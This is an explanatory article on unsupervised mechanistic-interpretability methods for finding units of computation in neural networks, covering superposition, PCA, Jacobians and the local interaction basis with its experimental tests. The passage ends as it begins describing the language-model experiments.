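# Unsupervised Methods for Finding Units of Computation in Neural Network Activations

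## What is a unit of computation, and why look for one without labels?

Unsupervised methods for finding units of computation divide a trained neural network into parts without researchers specifying in advance which parts to look for. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research that studies a network's internal workings to explain how it produces its output. Engineers don't design those workings directly; they choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training sets millions or billions of numerical weights. A unit of computation is a part of the network's internal state or machinery that does one identifiable job in producing the output. Programmers name and separate such parts when they write an ordinary computer program, but in a trained network researchers first have to work out where each part begins and ends. Researchers disagree about which parts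 are the right units, and the candidates include single neurons, patterns across many neurons, and pieces of the weights.

### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes in steps called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result and passes the new list on. A common function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation, and the length of the list is the layer's dimension, or width. In a layer of width three, an activation might be (0.2, 0, 1.7). Each entry is the value of one neuron, and the whole list marks a point in three-dimensional space.

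Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one running activation for each token, the residual stream. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers, short for multilayer perceptron, work on each position separately: they usually expand the activation into a wider list of neurons, apply the nonlinear function and shrink the result back down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one round of this as

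h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

leaving out some rescaling steps. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting values and everything that the layers so far have added.

A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern across the neurons, such as "one part of the first neuron to two parts of the third". We measure how strongly an activation points along a direction by multiplying their numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. A single neuron is a direction with only one nonzero entry.

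Whether that special case deserves attention depends on the layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that one could scramble the entries of a word's starting activation with any reversible linear transformation, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and have a network with identical behaviour. No axis is special in such a space, and the same goes for the residual stream. Inside an MLP layer the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which does single out the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and mostly reserve the word "neuron" for it. (A basis is a set of directions, no more than the layer has dimensions, in which one can write an activation.)

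### What a network stores and what it uses

Researchers use the word "feature" for a property that a network is thought to represent and use, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". The word has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the idea that a feature is a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the network expresses it.

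The causal clause matters because a network can hold information that it never uses. An observer can read a unit of representation off an activation, whereas a unit of computation has to affect the next step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and methods, describes an example from work by Hänni and colleagues. When a list of yes-or-no inputs passes through a suitable one-layer network with random weights, a simple linear readout of the result can indicate, for each pair of inputs and to a good approximation, whether both were "yes". Nobody trained the network to compute these combinations, and nothing downstream depends on them.

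A direction can vary a great deal from input to input and still have no effect on later layers. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) therefore look for what they call computationally-relevant features, meaning those that do affect later layers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic difficulty that the weights and nonlinear functions carry out the computation, while activations are only its inputs and outputs. On that view, even a perfect list of directions would not explain the steps between them.

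### Searching with and without labels

The obvious way to find a feature is to start with a labeled concept. To find a feature for French, for example, a researcher gathers French and non-French texts, records the network's activations on both, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. If the probe is linear, its weights give a direction for "French". Probes take little compute to train and are widely used, but a successful one shows only that the activations correlate with the label, and the network may not use that correlation. Further experiments can test whether it does, but probes still find only concepts that somebody already thought to define and label, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

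Their example of what this can miss is a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. A person might do such sums by carrying digits. The transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Someone probing for carried digits would have had no reason to label data for waves.

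An unsupervised method uses unlabelled activations and relies on an assumption about their structure instead of labels, for instance that the important directions are those with the most variation, or that only a few features are active at once. This means it can find something nobody expected. However, someone still has to work out what each direction represents, and the method will return directions even if its assumption is false.

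### Why many researchers gave up on single neurons

Early interpretability work mostly studied neurons one at a time, in the spirit of the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, and this sometimes worked well in image classifiers. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 that clearly detect curves. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Dreyer and colleagues found one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that fired on lipstick and wild boars, and another that fired on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Elhage and colleagues write that neurons matching a clean feature seem to be rare in large language models. Attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, are also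 polysemantic.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that fire for both senses of a word such as "bank". Standard measures count these neurons as evidence that concepts share a neuron, but most of them encode the word form and do not distinguish between the senses. A neuron may also track a single property that the observer does not recognise. For example, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a physical system would respond both to heating and to the mixing of two gases, and would look polysemantic to an observer who did not know that both increase entropy.

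Neurons that look easy to interpret also deserve suspicion. In 2021 experiments reported by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activate a trained neuron. Even so, by the mid-2020s most researchers working on language models had switched from studying neurons to studying directions, although some recent work argues that neurons are good enough.

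### Two hypotheses about where the features are

If features are directions but do not line up with neurons, there are two broad possibilities, which Bushnaq and colleagues compare. One is that the layer has at most as many features as dimensions, arranged in a basis that does not match the neuron axes. Suppose a layer with two neurons holds features A and B along perpendicular directions, rotated 45 degrees from the axes. One neuron's activation is then 0.71A + 0.71B and the other's is 0.71A − 0.71B (0.71 is roughly one over the square root of two). Both neurons are polysemantic, but no information is lost and the features do not interfere with each other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers A and B exactly, so the only task is to find the right rotation.

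The other possibility is superposition, in which the layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions and rarely using many at once. Such a set of feature directions is called overcomplete. No change of basis can give every feature its own basis direction, because a basis has only as many directions as the layer has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a layer can also be mixed, with some parts in superposition and others not.

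Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition, using networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list x of n made-up features, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A weight matrix W squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix then serves to restore it:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

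Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions. Without the ReLU, the network kept the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were active most of the time. When features were mostly zero, it stored more than five, at first by placing pairs of features in opposite directions and then in more elaborate arrangements.

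The features in these experiments are known because the experimenters made them up, and they designed them to be sparse. The result may not carry over to a language model. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Computing with shared neurons also seems harder to learn than storing features in shared dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. But Shi and colleagues describe a later dispute over a 50-neuron network trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. The advantage vanished when Bhagat and colleagues removed an unintended mixing of the features from the task. Trained on the clean task with the usual squared error, a network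 handled half the features and ignored the others. A shared code appeared only when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim penalised large errors more heavily, by raising errors to the fourth power. Each feature was then spread over 5 to 7 neurons, with each neuron helping to compute 10 to 12 features.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest picture of superposition that shows both its benefit and its cost has three features in a layer of width two. Place their directions, each of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

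w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each of these directions has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation is w₁, and reading it along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative values are interference, the effect of one feature on the readouts of others. A ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct values 1, 0 and 0, so in this case two dimensions represent three features without error.

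If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the activation is w₁ + w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the correct two features remain, but at half their true strength. The result is worse if the strengths are unequal. If the second feature's strength is 0.4 instead, its readout is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no readout of any kind can distinguish this case from an input with no features.

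The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are seldom active together. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 5% of the inputs that activate any feature activate more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share rises to 57%.

A researcher who saw only this layer's two neurons would find them polysemantic, just like the neurons in the 45-degree example, where there is no superposition. The researcher therefore couldn't tell which hypothesis is right from polysemantic neurons alone. Such neurons can arise even when every feature could have had its own neuron. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and that regularisation (a training penalty that favours simpler solutions) or noise can then keep them there.

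Gurnee and colleagues found more specific evidence in the early layers of language models, where individual neurons respond to a given compound word and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three such neurons picked it out almost perfectly. We would expect this under superposition, but they did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition. Both hypotheses remain open, and which one is true determines what kind of method could work. A search for a basis can succeed only if the features fit into one, while superposition requires an overcomplete set of directions, which sparse autoencoders try to learn.

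### Four standard tools

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. It subtracts the average activation, finds the direction of greatest variance, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to those already found. It can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions. In the three-feature layer, if the features are independent and equally common, the activations vary equally in every direction. Any perpendicular pair is then an equally valid result, and no pair contains all three features.

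The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, where either rotation may include a reflection. The amounts of stretch are the singular values, and the input directions that get stretched are the right singular vectors. An input direction with a singular value near zero has almost no effect on the result. PCA amounts to subtracting the average from a table of activations, with one row per input, and taking the SVD of the result.

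PCA and SVD of the activations do not account for what later layers do, but the Jacobian does. It is the matrix of gradients Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, which measure how much each output of a layer changes when each input changes slightly. For a purely linear layer, the Jacobian is just the weight matrix. If a ReLU follows, the rows for neurons whose output is zero become zero, so the Jacobian varies with the input and a researcher has to combine Jacobians from many inputs. Because it measures small changes, it can miss a neuron that is just below its threshold and would respond to a larger change.

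Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher sets a neuron, a direction or a connection to zero, or to its average value, and compares the network's outputs with and without the change. Gurnee and colleagues did this with neurons that detect French text. Removing one raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so neurons that detect French equally clearly may differ greatly in how much they affect the output. A small effect can also mean that other parts of the network made up for the loss. A large effect is inconclusive too, because zeroing part of an activation may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, a risk that Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in their own ablations.

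## How does the local interaction basis work?

The local interaction basis (LIB) is a method for the case without superposition, where a layer's features fit into a basis. It combines PCA of the activations with an SVD of the Jacobians to the next layer, so it ranks directions by their effect on that layer as well as their variance. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research developed LIB and published it in May 2024 with a theory that starts from the weights to explain why the method should work.

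### Many settings of the weights, one function

Different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. If we double every weight and offset going into a ReLU neuron and halve every weight coming out of it, the network's outputs do not change. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) points out that the size of a weight is therefore not always meaningful on its own. Attention heads have a similar redundancy, because two of a head's weight matrices affect the output only through their product, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product.

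Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this redundancy degeneracy and argue that it hides a network's structure. The weights and activations reflect both the computation and arbitrary details of the parameter setting that training happened to reach. A description that is the same for every equivalent setting would leave out those details, and they conjecture that it would be easier to interpret.

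To quantify the redundancy they use singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Let the loss be the error that training minimises, shifted so that its lowest value is zero. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is below ε. The local learning coefficient λ describes how fast this volume shrinks:

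λ = lim (ε → 0) of ε · d log V(ε)/dε,

which means that V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ. For a network with only two weights, u and v, and the loss u² + v², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the contrasting example of the loss (u + v)². Only the sum matters there, so the low-loss settings form a strip whose width shrinks like ε^(1/2), and λ = 1/2. Doubling λ gives an effective parameter count, which is two for the disc and one for the strip.

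More generally, if N_free of a network's N weights can vary without changing the loss, and the loss rises quadratically along the rest, then λ = (N − N_free)/2. Free directions can also interact. With the loss w₁²w₂², moving either weight alone away from zero leaves the loss unchanged, but moving both raises it, so the effective parameter count, 2λ, is one instead of zero.

Singular learning theory predicts that training favours solutions with a low λ and that these generalise better to new data. Strictly, the prediction applies only at the lowest point of the loss, where real networks seldom end up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with a behavioural loss,

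L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²,

where θ* is the trained setting of the weights, θ is any other setting, f_θ(x) is the network's output with that setting and x runs over n training inputs. The trained network always has a behavioural loss of zero, and another setting reaches zero only if it gives the same output on every training input.

They also keep ε above zero, so that two settings that differ only by noise count as the same function. The effective parameter count at cutoff ε is N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε), where λ_B is the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss. This count can depend heavily on the cutoff. For a single weight w with loss 0.01w² + w⁴, it is about 1/2 at cutoffs far above 0.0001, where the w⁴ term dominates, and about 1 at cutoffs far below. How to choose the cutoff remains an open problem.

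Measuring λ in a large model is hard. The usual method estimates it by sampling weight settings near the trained ones. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that the sampler either moved weights by several times their own size, which changed the model's predictions, or stayed so close to the trained weights that the estimate reflected only the sampler's starting assumptions. LIB doesn't require an estimate of λ because it looks for particular sources of degeneracy.

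### Three sources of redundancy

Bushnaq and colleagues name three sources, and they do not expect the list to be complete. Two of them come from the chain rule for the gradient of an output with respect to a weight:

∂yₖ/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂yₖ/∂pᵢ) · fⱼ.

Here yₖ is one of the network's outputs, fⱼ is the activation of neuron j, Wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer, and pᵢ is the total input to neuron i before its ReLU. The gradient of yₖ with respect to Wᵢⱼ is the product of fⱼ and the gradient of yₖ with respect to pᵢ, so redundancy in either factor makes weights redundant.

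Activations are redundant when they are linearly dependent. If neuron 2's activation f₂ is always twice neuron 1's activation f₁, each neuron in the next layer receives w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ = (w₁ + 2w₂)f₁ from the pair. Only the sum w₁ + 2w₂ matters, so each neuron in the next layer has one more weight than it needs. The dependence might not hold on inputs outside the training data. But many training procedures penalise large weights, which pushes the unneeded part of the weights towards zero. The direction in which the training activations never vary then tends to have little effect on the next layer, even on new inputs.

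If the gradients are linearly dependent, some combination of the next layer's inputs has no effect on the network's output. Small changes to the weights that feed this combination therefore don't change the output, but larger changes may.

The remaining source of free parameters is ReLU neurons that switch on and off on the same inputs. Whenever two such neurons are on, both behave linearly, so one layer can mix their values and the next can unmix them. A group of s synchronised neurons contributes up to s² free parameters, s of which come from the rescaling that every ReLU neuron allows.

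### Which steps have a proof

Removing redundancy should also leave fewer interactions to explain. In the example with neurons 1 and 2, we can move the weight w₁ + 2w₂ onto neuron 1 and set the weight from neuron 2 to zero. Neuron 2 then has no connection to the next layer, and the outputs on the training data stay the same. Bushnaq and colleagues prove a general version for fully connected ReLU networks. For every parameter made redundant by exactly dependent activations or exactly synchronised ReLUs, we can choose a description in which at least one more pair of directions in adjacent layers does not interact.

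In real networks, however, dependence is only approximate, and the construction in the proof is awkward to extend to that case. The interaction basis, of which LIB is a variant, is a different construction proposed for practical use. Both constructions handle dependent activations. The interaction basis also removes redundancy in the gradients, which the proof leaves out, but it does not handle synchronised ReLUs, which the proof covers.

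A second proof, about LIB itself, applies to networks without nonlinear functions. It shows that each LIB direction in one layer connects to exactly one direction in the next, which is as sparse as interactions can get. For networks with nonlinear functions, experiments have to test the hope that LIB makes interactions sparser.

Deriving the basis from the theory also requires an approximation. A direction in weight space is free, to second order, if the behavioural loss has no curvature along it. Bushnaq and colleagues approximate the curvature within each layer by the product of two smaller matrices, one built from activations and one from gradients. This assumes that activations and gradients can be averaged separately, as if they were independent, and that curvature does not link the weights of different layers. Martens and Grosse had already tested both assumptions, but only in small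 networks.

Later work gives the approximation some support in larger models. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) used the same product to split weight matrices of the language model OLMo-2 7B into components with high and low curvature. Deleting the low-curvature components suppressed the recitation of memorised text while leaving logical reasoning largely intact. On a bracket-matching task, Ji and colleagues compared components' curvature with the effect of ablating them at 154 stages of Pythia-1B's training. Changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in its effect on the output (median partial rank correlation 0.51), but much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model.

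### The algorithm

LIB starts at the network's last layer and works backwards. For each earlier layer it does the following:

1. Record the layer's activations over a dataset and subtract their average.
2. Rotate them to their principal components.
3. Drop the directions with almost no variance.
4. Rescale each remaining direction to a variance of 1, which is called whitening.
5. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's LIB features with respect to the whitened activations, and stack all these Jacobians into one tall matrix.
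6. Rotate the activations to the right singular vectors of that matrix.
7. Drop the directions whose singular values are almost zero, since they have no effect on the next layer, and multiply each of the others by its singular value.

"LIB features" here just means the entries of an activation in the new basis, which may or may not match the features the network represents. Bushnaq and colleagues write the whole transformation as f̂ = Cf, with

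C = Λ^(1/2) V (D^(1/2))⁺ U H.

The matrices act from right to left. The vector f is the layer's activation with an extra entry that always equals 1, and f̂ is the same activation in the new basis. H uses the extra entry to subtract the average. U is the rotation to the principal components, and D is a diagonal matrix of the variances along them. The next matrix, (D^(1/2))⁺, divides each component by its standard deviation. The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which puts a zero where an ordinary inverse would divide by zero, so the method drops directions without variance. By default, the code treats values below 10⁻¹⁵ as zero.

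V and Λ come from the Jacobians. If J(x) is the Jacobian for input x, the method averages over n inputs,

M = (1/n) Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x) = VᵀΛV,

where the superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The rows of V are the right singular vectors of the stacked Jacobians. Λ is a diagonal table that holds, for each of these directions, the average over inputs of its squared effect on the next layer. Multiplying by Λ^(1/2) makes the size of each entry of f̂ reflect its importance.

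The method whitens the activations first because a direction's influence depends on both how much the activations vary along it and how strongly the next layer responds to it. After whitening, the activations vary equally along every direction, so the method can rank directions using the Jacobian alone.

The method only centres and rotates the last layer's activations (C = UH), because there is no next layer. For each earlier layer, the Jacobian measures effects on the next layer's features, which the method has already scaled by importance, so even a direction with a strong effect ranks low if the feature it affects is unimportant.

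The interaction basis in the theory paper differs from LIB only in using the Jacobian of the final layer's features at every step, instead of the next layer's. This version, the global interaction basis, measures each direction's effect on the output in a single step, but its Jacobians take more computation. Bushnaq and colleagues tried both, found similar results and kept the local one. The averaged Jacobian table is also useful by itself. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) computes it over 8,000 particle-physics events to rank directions in a model's activations by their average effect on the output.

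LIB requires each layer to depend only on the layer before it, so the transformer implementation includes the residual stream in every layer's activations. Attention also links token positions, so the full Jacobian has an entry for each pair of features at each pair of positions. To save computation, Bushnaq and colleagues add up the outputs at different positions with random plus and minus signs and take the gradient of the sum, which gives the right answer on average. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 85 million parameters, the Jacobian step still took on the order of 24 GPU-hours for 512,000 tokens.

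### A worked example

Suppose a layer of width two has the activation

x = (a + b, a − b),

where a and b are independent and average zero, a has variance 1 and b has variance 9. The next layer is the last one, and it computes a single number, (x₁ + x₂)/2 = a. Both neurons carry a mixture of a and b, but b has no effect on the output.

PCA separates a and b. The activation along the direction (0.71, −0.71) equals 1.41b and has variance 18, while the activation along (0.71, 0.71) equals 1.41a and has variance 2. PCA therefore ranks the b direction first, with 18/20 or 90% of the variance. Keeping only the top component would keep b and discard a, the only quantity the network uses.

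LIB begins with the same two directions. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, which is 4.24 for 1.41b and 1.41 for 1.41a. This leaves b/3 and a, each with variance 1. On every input, the gradient of the output is 0 with respect to b/3 and 1 with respect to a. The b direction therefore has a singular value of zero, and LIB drops it. The only nonzero row of C is (0.5, 0.5), which maps x to a.

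Now suppose the last layer outputs 0.1b as well as a. The gradient of 0.1b with respect to b/3 is 0.3, so the average squared effects are 1 for a and 0.09 for b. LIB keeps both directions, and b accounts for about 8% of the total squared effect. Without whitening, the gradient for b would be only a tenth of the gradient for a, which understates b's influence because b typically varies three times as much as a.

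### From a basis to an interaction graph

The basis gives each layer a list of features. To show how they connect, Bushnaq and colleagues build an interaction graph, with a node for every feature and an edge between every pair in adjacent layers. They measure the strength of an edge with integrated gradients, a method for dividing up credit for an output among the inputs that produced it:

Aᵢⱼ(x) = f̂ⱼ(x) ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ dα, with the gradient taken at z = α f̂(x).

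F is the function that turns one layer's features into the next layer's, and Aᵢⱼ(x) is the part of feature i's value that the method attributes to feature j on input x. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the features scale linearly from zero to their actual values, and the integral averages the gradient along this path.

A product of two features shows why the path matters. If F = z₁z₂, with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3, the output is 6. Multiplying each feature by the gradient at the end point credits each with 6, for a total of 12, twice the output. Along the path, the gradient with respect to z₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so z₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. Likewise, z₂ gets 3, and the credits add up to 6. For a ReLU layer, the gradient does not change along the path, so one gradient evaluation is enough.

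The strength of an edge is the root mean square of Aᵢⱼ(x) over the dataset, because positive and negative credits on different inputs could cancel in a plain average.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose integrated gradients because, they write, it is the only method with a certain set of desirable properties. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post defending the choice, lists five. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same credits. The credits should add up to the output. A feature with no influence should get no credit. The credits for a weighted sum of outputs should be the same weighted sum of the credits for each output. Finally, if we rotate the basis so that one axis lies along the activation, that axis should get all the credit.

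The post's argument for uniqueness rests on Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing costs among customers, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody's share is negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) had already shown that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks, whose outputs can fall as an input rises. It gives a counterexample that satisfies the first four requirements but lacks the form the theorem predicts, and repairs the result by adding another requirement. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives several other sets of requirements that uniquely determine the method. Integrated gradients is thus a reasonable choice, but the post's proof sketch has a gap.

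The starting point of the path is also a choice. It could be zero or the average activation, for example, and the two can give different credits. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to decide.

Most edges in such a graph are weak, and edge ablation tests how many edges the network needs. To remove the edge from feature j to feature i, the experimenter computes the next layer twice, first with feature j set to zero and then with it unchanged. Feature i takes its value from the first run, all other features take theirs from the second, and the rest of the network continues from this combination. Bushnaq and colleagues sort the edges by strength and remove as many as they can, weakest first, while keeping the network's accuracy or loss within a chosen limit. A smaller number of remaining edges indicates sparser interactions. This number can be misleading if an edge's strength is a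 poor guide to its importance, because the procedure may then remove an edge that matters and keep several that do not.

Bushnaq and colleagues then look for modules, which are groups of features that interact mostly with one another. They give a heuristic argument for expecting modules. Singular learning theory predicts that training favours redundancy, and a network has more redundancy when parts of it do not interact, because changing a redundant weight in one part cannot restrict how freely a weight in another can vary. The argument could fail if a task has no good modular solution, or if modularity raises the effective parameter count in some other way.

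The Leiden algorithm searches for the division of the graph into clusters that maximizes how far the total edge weight inside clusters exceeds the amount expected from each node's total edge weight alone. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2019), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, designed it after finding that up to 16% of the clusters from the older, popular Louvain algorithm were not connected. They proved that Leiden's clusters always are, though a connected cluster may not do one identifiable job.

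The algorithm receives the logarithm of the ratio between each edge's strength and a cutoff, which is the strength of the weakest edge that the network needs. The logarithm comes from a rough calculation in the theory, which adds the logarithms of separate connections between two modules. By that calculation, two connections at ten times the cutoff tie the modules together as much as one connection at a hundred times the cutoff.

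### What the method assumes

The most important assumption is that the basis is not overcomplete. If a two-dimensional layer has three equally common features 120 degrees apart, PCA has no preferred direction. Adding the Jacobian does not help if three output neurons each respond to one of the features through a ReLU, because the averaged Jacobian table M is then, by symmetry, also the same in every direction. Neither rotation in LIB has anything to align with, so the method returns an arbitrary pair of directions.

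Apollo Research made this assumption because it wanted to start with the simplest version of the theory and bet on an alternative to the superposition hypothesis, which other groups were pursuing. LIB worked fairly well on small networks but poorly on language models, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this assumption caused the poor results.

LIB also inherits a restriction from PCA, which Barez and colleagues criticize for forcing directions to be perpendicular even though the underlying features often correlate or partly overlap. LIB is slightly more flexible, because its directions are perpendicular only after whitening and can be at other angles in the original activation space. But its features are still always uncorrelated over the dataset, because LIB whitens the activations and then rotates them. If a network represents two properties that tend to occur together, such as "this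 text is in French" and "this text mentions Paris", LIB cannot return a pure direction for each.

Averaging over the whole dataset is another risk, because a direction that matters greatly on a few inputs can have a small average effect. LIB would rank such a direction low, though it would drop it only if the average effect were almost exactly zero. Merullo and colleagues found a similar problem with weights. When they deleted low-curvature components from OLMo-2 7B, the model got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts.

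The theory likewise counts a weight as redundant only if it is redundant across the entire dataset. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) extends the idea to subsets of the data, on the grounds that a model with many redundant weights overall probably has additional ones on any given subset. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) also builds on this idea by splitting the weights into parts that the network needs on some inputs but not on others.

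## What did tests of the local interaction basis find?

Bushnaq and colleagues, who introduced LIB, tested it against PCA on two kinds of small network and two language models. LIB beat PCA on some measures in the small networks, but it made the language models no easier to understand. Since LIB starts with PCA, a difference between the two indicates what LIB's extra steps add. PCA is a weak baseline, though, and the team judged features from sparse autoencoders easier to interpret than LIB's.

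### Modular addition

One of the small networks performs modular addition on the numbers from 0 to 112. Researchers already knew that transformers use waves for this task. The network gives each candidate answer a a score proportional to

cos(2π(x + y − a)/113),

which is highest when a is correct. For 100 + 20 the correct answer is 7, and the cosine is then cos(2π) = 1. In practice a network adds up several such waves with different frequencies, which widens the gap between the correct answer and its neighbours.

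Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. They trained each on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to solve all the others. With so few inputs, one can list them all, break the activation along any direction into waves, and calculate how much of its variance each frequency explains. This provides something close to a known answer for checking a method.

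LIB did better than PCA at leaving out directions that the network does not use. For each network, the team looked at the first 25 directions in the layer between attention and the MLP and counted those with incoming edges in the interaction graph but no outgoing ones. They found about 14 in the PCA bases and 3 in the LIB bases, out of 125 each. They counted roughly, by eye, and expected some false positives, and six of the PCA directions came from a single network. They attribute the difference to leftover information in the residual stream, which later steps ignore but PCA keeps if it varies enough. The difference was larger just before the output, but PCA's failure there is less interesting because only a linear map remains, and running PCA after that map would avoid the problem.

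LIB was no better than PCA at separating the frequencies. Across four of the five networks, 61 of LIB's directions and 63 of PCA's had more than 90% of their variance at one frequency, counting the top ten directions in each layer. LIB's higher total comes entirely from the fifth network, where it found 13 such directions and PCA found 5. Directions near the output can usefully combine frequencies, so this measure is most informative in the early layers.

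The edge ablation results were also mixed. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP it needed fewer in three and more in two. In one network, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, nearly as few as the 131 and 82 for the global interaction basis, which takes more compute.

The search for modules worked only sometimes. In the best graph, the clusters mostly separated the network's three most important frequencies. The team chose that network because it was the simplest of the five, and they changed a setting of the clustering algorithm from its default for this graph. The other graphs were less clear. Researchers can pick the best graph and adjust the setting when they know what the modules should look like, but they don't know this for a language model.

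### Animals and vehicles

The other small networks classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five of them, each with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons. These networks classified 46.6 to 48.4% of test images correctly, only somewhat better than the 41% that logistic regression achieves on the raw pixels. An early network designed for images reached 87%. The team expected their networks to rely on simple cues such as hue and brightness.

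Here, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of every network to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In the network the paper describes in detail, 25 edges between each pair of adjacent layers were enough, although the two hidden layers have 3,600 possible edges between them.

The graph of that network contained a chain of unusually strong edges from the pixels to the output, and the features along it all helped to tell animals from vehicles. The team measured how well they separated the two using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen animal picture scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle picture, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's full output had an AUROC of 0.946. A single LIB direction in the final layer reached 0.932, while PCA spread the distinction over several directions.

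That score shows only a correlation. The animal-or-vehicle label explained 54% of the variance along the direction, so the direction might have had a second function. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each image's activation along the direction with the average for images of the correct kind, animal or vehicle, and changed nothing else. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

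This is stronger evidence because it depends on how the network uses the direction. If later steps ignored the direction, overwriting it would have changed nothing, however well it correlated with the label. If the direction also carried other important information, replacing its whole range of values with two would have destroyed that information and probably lowered the accuracy. The size of the gain is also consistent with fixing confusions between animals and vehicles. The original network told the two apart 88.2% of the time and named the right class 47.6% of the time, so it named the right class in about 54% of the cases where it got the kind right. If that rate held after every such confusion was fixed, accuracy would rise to about 54%, close to the observed figure.

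The intervention gave the network part of the answer, so the gain does not mean that the team built a better classifier. The team also did not report the same intervention on PCA directions, so the experiment supports their interpretation of this direction more than it supports LIB over PCA.

### GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M

The language models were GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a residual stream of width 768. TinyStories-1M, which was trained on simple stories, has a million parameters, 8 layers and a residual stream of width 64.

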